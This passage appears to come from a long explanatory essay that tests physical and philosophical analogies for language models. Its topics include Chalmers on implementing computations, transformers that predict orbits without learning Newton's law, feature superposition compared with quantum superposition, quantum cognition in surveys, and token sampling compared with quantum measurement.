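Chalmers objects that the labels cover only what happened on one occasion. An object runs a program only if it would also move to the right next state under other conditions and from states it never reached. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a rock that grows warmer in the morning sun. Someone could label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, but the same rock at the same temperature in the evening might cool instead.

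Chalmers concedes that this reply is not enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting then gives a new sequence of states to label, so there are enough to cover the states that the automaton did not visit. The rock now runs every automaton that takes no input. Automata with inputs are harder to fake, but a machine that keeps a record of its inputs can still count as a more complicated one. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would count as testing whether numbers are prime if the prime-testing program also always outputs 0.

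Chalmers therefore requires the object to have a separate part for each part of the program, and the parts must respond to one another as the program specifies. A fake would need every part to keep a record of all the others. With three parts, the fake would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such impossibly large fakes would still meet the requirement, and that requiring separate physical regions may be too strict, since computers move data around in memory.

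A similar dispute now concerns algorithms inside neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) applies an idea like Chalmers's, in which a network implements an algorithm if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers can use arbitrarily complicated mappings. In experiments, even networks with random weights matched algorithms almost perfectly. Someone who claims that a language model solves a problem by a particular method therefore has to limit the mappings before looking for a match.

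If Chalmers is right, a defender of Wang's comparison can still claim that a computer running a language model really carries out the model's update rule. If "river" in the prompt were replaced with "savings", the computer would calculate new attention weights, hidden states and logits, whereas a rock or a recording of the earlier output would not change. But the calculator and the random-word generator also carry out their rules in this sense, so whatever sets the language model apart must come from its particular rule and how its parts work together. Chalmers considers it plausible but not obvious that the right causal organization is enough for a mind, and calls that the harder half of the story.

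## Law: predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary orbits, unlike language, follow a known law, so researchers can test whether a transformer that predicts orbits correctly has also learned that law.

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Kepler's laws predicted planetary positions very well, but they covered nothing except orbits. Decades later, Isaac Newton derived them from a force that pulls any two bodies together:

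F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to cannonballs and tides. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, describes the difference: "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts a curve drawn through old observations with Kepler's ellipse, where a few numbers, such as the orbit's period and eccentricity (how elongated it is), yield every position. But we can't tell from the shape of an orbit alone how strongly the sun would pull on a body somewhere else.

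### One orbit, two laws

Even a perfect record of an orbit can fit more than one law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, imagine an object circling a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. At a distance r, its acceleration towards the centre is 1/r² under gravity and r under a spring-like pull. Both equal 1 at distance 1, so the two laws produce the same circle with the same timing, and no recording of it can distinguish them.

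A different experiment, releasing the object from rest at distance 2, can distinguish the two laws. At that distance, gravity accelerates the object at 1/4 and the spring-like pull accelerates it at 2. After 0.4 units of time, the object is at distance 1.98 under gravity but 1.84 under the spring-like pull. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) adds that a nearly circular orbit distinguishes the two laws only weakly.

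Elongated orbits reveal more about the force. Gravity and a spring-like pull both produce ellipses, but gravity pulls towards a focus of the ellipse, while a spring-like pull is towards its centre. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports that a program built to search for equations recovered the inverse-square force from 30 years of daily positions of 308 asteroids. Positions alone can therefore be enough to find the law if a program is built to search for one, but a transformer trained only to predict the next position is not instructed to do so.

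### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had up to ten planets that orbited their star under Newton's law and did not affect one another. The network received positions at intervals of a week or six months and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

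Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network had also acquired a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and the rules by which it changes. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) gives two conditions for a faithful world model. Different states of the world must have different representations, and updating the representation must give the same result as letting the world change and then representing the new state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems that learn to control simulated devices such as a pendulum. Some controlled their devices well but predicted their own next representations badly, so success at a task is poor evidence of a faithful world model.

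Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network extrapolates from a few examples. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not in others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to extrapolate based on masses, positions and velocities.

1. Specify the world model to test for. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
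2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and for orbits each output was a randomly chosen linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune, or train further, a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their outputs.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states receive similar outputs, and inputs with different states different ones. For comparison, do the same with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state.

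A simpler example is an object that moves along a row of five positions, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice. The network's only input is a list of moves, each of which is left, right or stay. From position 1, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. In each dataset, every position has a random label, 0 or 1. If the network keeps track of the position, it should give both lists the same label after fine-tuning.

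Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The network was given only the list of moves, and the state was the arrangement of the discs. After training, the transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal every time on the lattice and 99.9% of the time in Othello. It did much worse on the probe. In the table, 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and "untrained" means fine-tuning started from random weights.

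| Transformer | Same output for the same state | Different outputs for different states |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Lattice, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Othello, trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores also depended on the type of network. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same lattice. All the networks did better on lattices with fewer positions.

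This is partly because predicting legal moves does not require the full state. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the lattice all allow the same three moves, so a network can treat them alike without predicting an illegal one. Two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. The trained transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed.

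But a low score on the probe is better evidence of an incomplete world model than of none at all. In another Othello test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer trained on moves and an untrained one to predict whether black or white had more discs. The trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, although the untrained one had done at least as well on the probe. The trained transformer had clearly learned something useful from the moves.

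### Forces that make no sense

The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different orbital states and different outputs for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then tested it on force directly by fine-tuning it on the planets of our solar system, with the correct force given at 1% of the points. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the transformer's answers, calling each sample a galaxy, and got five different formulas. Two of them appear here beside Newton's law, where m₁ is the planet's mass.

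| | Force is proportional to | Effect of doubling the distance r |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² | Falls to a quarter |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | None |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Can rise, fall or change sign |

The five formulas probably differ because no short formula describes the fine-tuned network's answers well. All five were fitted to the same network, so it did not literally switch from one law to another. Symbolic regression can find the right law, since it recovered Newton's law for all five galaxies when Vafa and colleagues used the oracle's answers instead.

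A possible objection is that an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. A star pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet also needs more force to accelerate, so light and heavy planets follow the same path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data. For our solar system, they also removed the effect of the masses by rescaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both moved noticeably. Symbolic regression then gave m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance but is still wrong.

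### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure on how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which stood for equal intervals between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun). Neighbouring intervals are about 0.014 units apart, but before training their embeddings are random vectors, as unrelated as the embeddings of "river" and "lent".

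Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well training had repaired this. They looked for a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in each embedding that would give the token's true coordinate. The best one had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit decoded this way became four blurred clouds, which preserved the rough order of the positions but not the distances between close neighbours. Calculating a force that depends on r requires those distances. They concede that the network might store positions in a form that a linear probe misses, which seems quite possible given how accurate its predictions were.

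Smaller vocabularies gave better maps. In tests on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error, 1 − R², was about

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V intervals and D training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality. With 7,000 intervals, however, more data brought smaller and smaller gains.

Another solution is to drop the tokens and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave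 better predictions than tokens at every data size they tested.

The network then predicted orbits well, but it still had not consistently learned Newton's description. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test how precisely its hidden states represented the force and the shape and orientation of the ellipse. Which of these the hidden states represented most precisely depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network could use.

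| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it, as Kepler did. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse without using the law of gravity, but they are enough for Newton's method. Suppose a planet moves in a circle around a star, in units where the radius and speed are both 1, and goes from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. If no force acted on it, it would repeat that step and arrive at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it by 1 towards the star, which shifts the result by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), the correct next position on the circle.

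Both networks therefore learned from correct orbits and predicted them, but they represented different things. The description a network used depended on the context length chosen for training, and not only on the orbits it learned from. Accuracy does not show which network is more Newtonian. Longer contexts gave smaller errors because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

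Even the short-context network falls short of Newton's law in some respects. The simulations used a single star with a fixed mass, so they could not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. The example shows that a network given two positions has to compute something very close to the force just to predict the next position. An R² of 0.999 is therefore less surprising than it looks. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their network would use the force in a new task.

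### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) defend the original kind of transformer, objecting that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze its weights and fitted a linear probe for force to the hidden states of one of its later layers. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's computation accounted for some of the first probe's accuracy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's predictions and the true forces was 0.05.

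Internò and colleagues also found that during fine-tuning, the later layers lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. They suspect that the fine-tuning data were too narrow, because every star in them had the same mass. This could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. It is a less convincing explanation for the test on 10,000 systems, because Vafa and colleagues describe the stars in that test as having many different masses.

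The frozen network didn't clearly contain Newton's law either. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's estimates was 0.1/r² plus a complicated sine term. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance, unlike gravity. For Venus, the correlation with the true force was only about 0.4.

These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a linear probe can detect information about force in the hidden states even if the network doesn't use it when learning a new task. Researchers would need evidence that the network applies this information across different orbits and tasks before calling it a law.

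*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the 7,000 intervals and next-token prediction but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the network also had to estimate each planet's angular momentum, a quantity that combines mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the squared error in predicted positions from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units, averaged over three training runs.

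They also fine-tuned their networks on 25 correct forces per orbit and scored the predictions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.54 when the network used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its hidden states would change. A cosine of 0.54 still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, and the force results come from a single training run.

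More accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. Angular momentum drifted more in the predictions of the network with the smallest position error, 0.06, than in those of a similar network with an error of 0.20. A planet's predicted position can be close to its true position even if the predicted motion violates a conservation law.

### What the orbit tests say about large models

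In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues report tests of three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

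This was a small test, and knowing Newton's law was not enough to pass it. The prompt labeled the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force. A model that could state the law might still have failed to recognize that these numbers were forces, or made mistakes writing out hundreds of values.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has language models run experiments to find the laws of invented worlds. In one two-dimensional world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments. It proposed a force that falls off as 1/r, justified this with Gauss's law (which relates a field to its source), and used a circular orbit to check the force's strength. However, it missed a constant northward acceleration that acted on everything. Its answer was incomplete but based on real physics, unlike the orbit transformer's senseless formulas.

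The orbit transformers were small, specialized networks trained only on coordinates, whereas general language models also learn from textbooks that state Newton's law and apply it. The orbit experiments show that a network can predict correctly without having found the law, but not that today's large models have not learned physics. Vafa told MIT that the study tested only whether AI had so far made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it could.

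## Superposition: one word for several different things

Wang describes a network's workings by comparing its attention heads to a quantum superposition. AI researchers also use "superposition" for the way a network stores information and for the several meanings a word can have, and some use it for the characters a chatbot could play. In physics, the term has a narrower meaning than any of these.

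A qubit is the simplest quantum system. Measuring it gives one of two results, 0 or 1. Physicists describe its state with two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each result. The probability of each result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude (the Born rule). If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. In the equal superposition, both amplitudes are 1/√2, so each result has a probability of 1/2.

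A fair coin under a cup also has a probability of 1/2 for each side, but only because nobody has looked. The corresponding case for qubits is a mixture, in which half of the qubits are 0, half are 1, and nobody knows which are which. Measuring them straight away cannot distinguish a mixture from an equal superposition. The Hadamard gate, a standard operation in quantum computing, can. It turns the amplitudes (a, b) into

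((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

The equal superposition becomes (1, 0), which always gives 0 when measured. A qubit that was 0 becomes (1/√2, 1/√2), and one that was 1 becomes (1/√2, −1/√2). Each of these gives 0 half the time, so the mixture does too.

| State | Chance of 0 if measured at once | Chance of 0 after the Hadamard gate |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition (1/√2, 1/√2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Superposition (1/√2, −1/√2) | 1/2 | 0 |
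| Equal mixture of 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gate produced 0 every time because the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 cancel, which is called interference. This could not have happened if every qubit had been either 0 or 1 all along. Every amplitude has an angle called its phase. A plus sign means that the phases of the two amplitudes differ by 0°, and the minus sign in the second row means that they differ by 180°. If they differ by φ, the chance of 0 after the gate is cos²(φ/2). The phase difference has no effect if the qubit is measured directly, but it can change the result if the qubit goes through the gate first.

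Something can be a sum without being a quantum superposition. For example, a walk to the northeast is the sum of a walk north and a walk east.

### More features than dimensions

The usual meaning of "superposition" in AI research comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain why a single neuron (one of the numbers inside a network) often responds to several unrelated things. They supposed that a network represents each feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its vector space. The network can then store more features than the space has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly. This feature superposition is separate from quantum superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly exclude from their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

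Shi and colleagues give an example in which a network stores two features in a single number. The number is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0 and look like neither. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, that happens 0.25% of the time. Unlike in quantum mechanics, where a state and its negative are physically the same, 1 and −1 here stand for different features.

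Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (revised August 2026), Karl Svozil, a theoretical physicist at TU Wien, compares the geometry of high-dimensional spaces with quantum mechanics. He explains that a space of d dimensions has at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of available directions grows exponentially with d if small overlaps are acceptable. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions.

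The price is cross-talk. Suppose a hidden state contains two features, with directions u and v of length 1 and strengths a and b:

h = au + bv

Reading the first feature by taking the dot product with u gives

u·h = a + b(u·v)

With a = b = 1 and u·v = 0.03, the reading is 1.03 instead of 1. If k other features of similar strength with random directions are present, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error is about √(k/d). For k = 40 and d = 1,000, this is √0.04 = 0.2. Four times as many active features would double it. The error depends on how many features are active at once, not how many the network can store. But √(k/d) is an average for random directions. If all 40 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to more than the feature being read.

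Elhage and colleagues call cross-talk "interference", which makes the two subjects sound even more alike. Svozil finds that they share some geometry. Suppose an air molecule near a qubit ends up in one state if the qubit is 0 and in another if it is 1. If the dot product of those two states is a real number r, the chance of 0 after the Hadamard gate drops from 1 to (1 + r)/2. For r = 0.03 this is 0.515, so the superposition has become almost indistinguishable from a mixture, a process physicists call decoherence. A small dot product suppresses an unwanted term in both cases, but decoherence requires a quantum system that interacts with its surroundings, and a language model isn't divided into a system and surroundings in this way. Svozil concludes that the two cases share algebra but not a physical mechanism.

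### Feature superposition in trained models

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated feature superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls feature superposition a hypothesis for large language models.

The main obstacle is that nobody has a list of a real model's features. A neuron that responds to several things doesn't prove that features overlap, because two perpendicular features rotated 45° from the neurons would also make each neuron respond to both. Researchers therefore estimate the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Many of these directions make sense to people, and changing some of them changes what the model does. However,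 Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those directions.

The theory has made successful predictions in small networks. If directions overlap, an attacker can fool a network by making many tiny changes to its input whose cross-talk adds up. As superposition formed in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment by Stevinson and colleagues in which a network had as many dimensions as categories to tell apart. Its directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

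Overlap also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a small network from different random starts. The useful connections were similar in both copies, while the spurious ones, which came from overlap, were unrelated. They call the work very preliminary, and repeating the analysis for every connection in a large model would take too much computation.

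Real features are also less random than √(k/d) assumes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The network had 1,000 numbers to store the list, and it gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together, so "December" helped it recover "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, though it comes from how often words appear together and doesn't involve quantum phase. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as other researchers have found in language models.

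### "Bank" as an average of its senses

Some researchers also use "superposition" to describe ambiguity. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vector of an ambiguous word is a "linear superposition" of vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each sense is used. They studied older methods that give a word the same vector in every sentence. In the river bank example, let the riverside sense of "bank" be (2, 0) and the financial sense (0, 2). If writers use each sense half the time, the vector for "bank" is (1, 1). If nine uses in ten are financial, it is (0.2, 1.8).

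Arora and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of text, in which a topic vector makes words with similar vectors more likely. In that model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. Some occurrences of "bank" are near "water" and "mud" and others are near "loan" and "money", so the average mixes the two contexts in proportion to their frequency.

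To test the result on real text, they picked random pairs of words and replaced both words of each pair with a single invented word. They then compared the invented word's vector with the predicted average, which was a fair approximation. With 1,000 pairs and vectors from a method called GloVe, the cosine of the angle between the two was 0.91 on average, but the error was still about 32% of the vector's length. With 30,000 pairs, the error rose to 51%.

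These weights are frequencies, so they cannot be negative and they add up to 1. The average is therefore more like the coin under the cup than like the equal superposition. Svozil points out that it is not a quantum mixture either, because it is a single vector of real numbers and no rule connects it to the results of a measurement. The vector (1, 1) doesn't show which senses went into it, because it is also the average of (2, 2) and (0, 0). Arora and colleagues therefore recovered the senses by looking for about 2,000 directions that many words share, such as a clothing direction shared by "tie" and "shoe".

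A transformer then changes the embedding of "bank" to suit the context, for example to (3.0, 0.3) after "river". This computation involves no random choice between senses, and Svozil notes that the result need not be an average of fixed sense vectors.

Svozil offers a quantum comparison for ambiguity that doesn't treat a word as a sum of its senses. In three or more dimensions, two quantum measurements can share one possible result and differ in all the others. Similarly, each sense of "bank" could have its own set of perpendicular directions, with one direction, representing the word itself, shared by every set. This alone predicts nothing, because any direction belongs to many such sets. But one could predict that every occurrence of "bank" has the same component along the shared direction, whatever its sense. Svozil describes how to test this on occurrences that weren't used to find the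 direction.

### Attention heads as simultaneous states

Wang holds that the model consolidates the heads' simultaneous "states" into a single vector "only during final output generation".

Wang's own formula for attention contradicts this, because it combines the heads' results into one vector in every layer's attention step. A model with 48 layers, such as Solar Open 2, does this 48 times for each token. The feed-forward step in each layer then works on the combined vector.

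The heads also are not mutually exclusive alternatives, unlike the 0 and 1 that measuring a qubit can give. For "bank", one head may add the information that a river is nearby and another that the noun is definite. Both can be true, and the model keeps both.

The heads' results add up and can cancel, as amplitudes do, but changing a sign has a different effect. Changing the sign of one amplitude in the equal superposition leaves the direct probabilities at one half. In the river bank example, attention adds (1.7, 0.2) to the vector (1, 1). If it subtracted (1.7, 0.2) instead, the vector would be (−0.7, 0.8), which the feed-forward step would leave unchanged, and the probability of "flooded" would drop from 0.73 to about 0.12. The sign affects the output directly, so it does not behave like a quantum phase.

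### A wave function for meaning

Laine (2025) takes the quantum comparison much further in *Semantic Wave Functions*. Laine asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose a number between 0 and 1, and to answer "heads" if it was below 0.5 and "tails" otherwise. Over many repetitions in one conversation, about half the answers were "heads". Laine describes the model as being in a superposition of the two answers, each with a squared amplitude of about 0.5.

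This description would fit any probabilities, because every probability has a square root. It also doesn't determine the phase, since a plus sign, a minus sign and anything between them all give one half. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the Hadamard gate. It is also uncertain whether each answer had a probability of one half, because GPT-4o could see its earlier answers, and a model that strictly alternated between "heads" and "tails" would also have produced half of each.

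Laine acknowledges that standard embeddings contain no complex amplitudes, and proposes to add them. The model for this is the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass through two openings and interfere on a screen. If the waves from the openings have sizes A₁ and A₂, the intensity at a point on the screen is

P = A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂ cos φ

where φ is the difference in phase. In Laine's version, the openings are two meanings or contexts. Laine assumes that φ = βθ, where θ is the angle between two embeddings and β is a constant.

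Whether two embeddings reinforce each other or cancel then depends on β. Laine measured a cosine of 0.87 between the embeddings of the sentence "I want to talk about cats." and the word "cats", so θ is about 0.52 radians. If both waves have size 1, P is 3.7 for β = 1, where they reinforce each other, 2.0 for β = 3, where they have no effect on each other, and almost 0 for β = 6, where they cancel. Laine's derivation gives no way to choose between these values of β.

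Laine also pictures the two senses of "bank" as two valleys with a hill between them. Context determines which valley the word's wave function settles in, and a change of context can make it tunnel through the hill, as quantum particles do. A ball rolling between the valleys as context tilts the landscape would illustrate the same thing without quantum mechanics. Tunnelling would add something if it led to a prediction about how often the sense changes as the hill gets wider, but that would require a way to measure the hill in a model. Laine describes all of these as analogies, not literal physical equivalences.

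### Quantum mathematics for human judgements

Quantum cognition is a research programme in psychology that uses the mathematics of quantum probability to describe human judgements. It does not depend on any quantum process in the brain. Its best-known success concerns question order in surveys. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest.

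| Order | Clinton honest | Gore honest | Different answers for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 60% | 22.1% |
| Gore first | 57% | 68% | 22.5% |

The order of the questions changed both men's ratings but hardly affected how many people answered differently about the two. The psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer had derived from a quantum model that this number should be the same in either order. In the model's simplest form, a person's opinion is a vector in a plane. Each question has two perpendicular directions, one for "yes" and one for "no", and answering turns the vector to the direction of the answer. Suppose the "yes" directions for Clinton and Gore are 28° apart. After a "yes" for Clinton, the chance of a "no" for Gore is sin² 28°, or 0.22. After a "no" for Clinton, the chance of a "yes" for Gore is also 0.22. The answers therefore differ 22% of the time,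 whatever the person's initial opinion and whichever question comes first.

The 28° angle was chosen to match the poll, but the equality between the two orders holds for any angle. A plane is too simple to fit the rest of the data, since it would give Gore 50% after Clinton instead of 60%. But the equality also holds in spaces with more dimensions, and researchers have found that it holds approximately in 72 sets of survey and laboratory data. Unlike Wang's comparison and Laine's, the quantum model has made a definite prediction that could have failed.

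Kang shows that a classical rule produces exactly the same equality, so the equality doesn't prove that the quantum model is right. Suppose each person repeats the first answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. The chance that the two answers differ is then the same in both orders, although the ratings change. For people, other survey results count against this kind of rule. It predicts that the shift in ratings is proportional to the gap between them, and researchers found almost no such relation.

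The standard quantum model has other problems. If someone says "yes" to Clinton and then "yes" to Gore, the 28° version predicts a 22% chance that they will say "no" when asked about Clinton again, but people tend to repeat their earlier answer. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) reports that the standard theory cannot account for both this repetition and the order effects, though a more general quantum formalism can. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) uses the equality to argue against quantum models of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone.

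Kang tried the survey test on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model's answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and for 7 of 8 pairs when Kang told it to answer as a survey respondent. Some results also changed with the labels used for "yes" and "no". The answers varied too little for the test to show what kind of process produced them.

### What would support a phase

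Svozil constructs a small quantum version of attention to show what a transformer would need. In it, "bank" has equal amplitudes for its financial and riverside senses, with a phase difference of φ. Reading the sense directly gives each one half the time, whatever φ is. A second kind of reading, corresponding to the Hadamard gate, depends on φ and gives one of its results with probability cos²(φ/2). Svozil adds that φ has no linguistic meaning in this construction and that there is no rule for how a text would set it.

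Transformers use real numbers, but that alone doesn't rule out quantum-like superposition, because a program can store a complex number as two real ones. Many language models also contain angles that work somewhat like phases. Rotary position embedding rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score depends on the difference between two angles. But this difference represents how far apart the tokens are, and softmax exponentiates the score, whereas the Born rule squares the magnitude of an amplitude.

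To find a quantum-like phase φ between two senses of a word, researchers would need a fixed rule for calculating φ from a hidden state. Changing only φ should leave the direct reading of the senses unchanged and move the second reading along the cos² curve, including at angles between 0° and 180°. An ordinary network could learn to imitate one such curve, so the rule would also have to predict the results correctly for words and prompts that researchers hadn't used to find it.

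Laine suggests that synonyms might have similar phases and antonyms opposite ones. Researchers could test whether such phases help by training two sets of word vectors on the same text and comparing their predictions on new text. One set would use 500 complex numbers per word and the other 1,000 real numbers. If the complex vectors predicted better, that would support using quantum mathematics to describe language, as psychologists use it for surveys, but the computer's stored numbers would still not be a quantum state.

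## Measurement: choosing a token as collapse

Wang's last comparison is between picking a token and measuring a quantum system. The program goes from a list of probabilities to a single token, much as measurement leaves one of several possible results, a change physicists call collapse.

Measuring a qubit picks a result at random and changes the qubit's state to match. Suppose its amplitudes for 0 and 1 are 0.8 and 0.6. By the Born rule, the measurement gives 0 with probability 0.64 and 1 with probability 0.36. If it gives 0, the amplitudes become 1 and 0, so a second measurement also gives 0. No later measurement of that qubit can recover the original amplitudes.

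Some quantities also cannot have definite values at the same time. Call the ordinary measurement Z, and let X be the measurement made by applying a Hadamard gate, performing Z, and applying a second Hadamard gate. If Z has just given 0, repeating it immediately will always give 0. But if X is performed in between, the second Z gives 0 only half the time. Physicists call Z and X incompatible because no state makes both results certain.

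Copying the qubit first would avoid these limits, but it is impossible because quantum operations are linear. A device acts on a sum by acting on each part and adding the results, so one that turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 would turn the equal superposition into (00 + 11)/√2. Two independent copies would be (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2, which is a different state. To estimate unknown amplitudes, physicists have to prepare many qubits in the same way and measure each one.

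### What sampling changes

In the river bank example, the program has computed the probabilities of "flooded", "closed" and "lent" before it picks anything.

| | Measuring a qubit | Sampling a token |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | One qubit doesn't reveal them | The program can print the whole list |
| Copies | Impossible if the state is unknown | As many as anyone wants |
| Drawing again | Requires a new qubit | Uses the same list |
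| What changes | The qubit's own state | The text, which is one token longer |
| Source of the chance | Standard theory gives no cause for the particular result | A number generator, which greedy decoding doesn't use |
| Other quantities | Incompatible ones become uncertain | All numbers in the model stay readable, in any order |

Sampling a token doesn't change the weights or the vectors of earlier tokens. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that the stored keys and values depend only on the tokens and the weights, so chance affects the computation only through the token the program emits. If the program draws "closed" and someone then replaces it with "flooded", the model continues exactly as if the program had drawn "flooded".

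The program that chooses tokens could get its random numbers from a device that measures photons. Each token would then depend on a real quantum measurement, but that measurement would happen in the device, and the model would compute the same probabilities as before.

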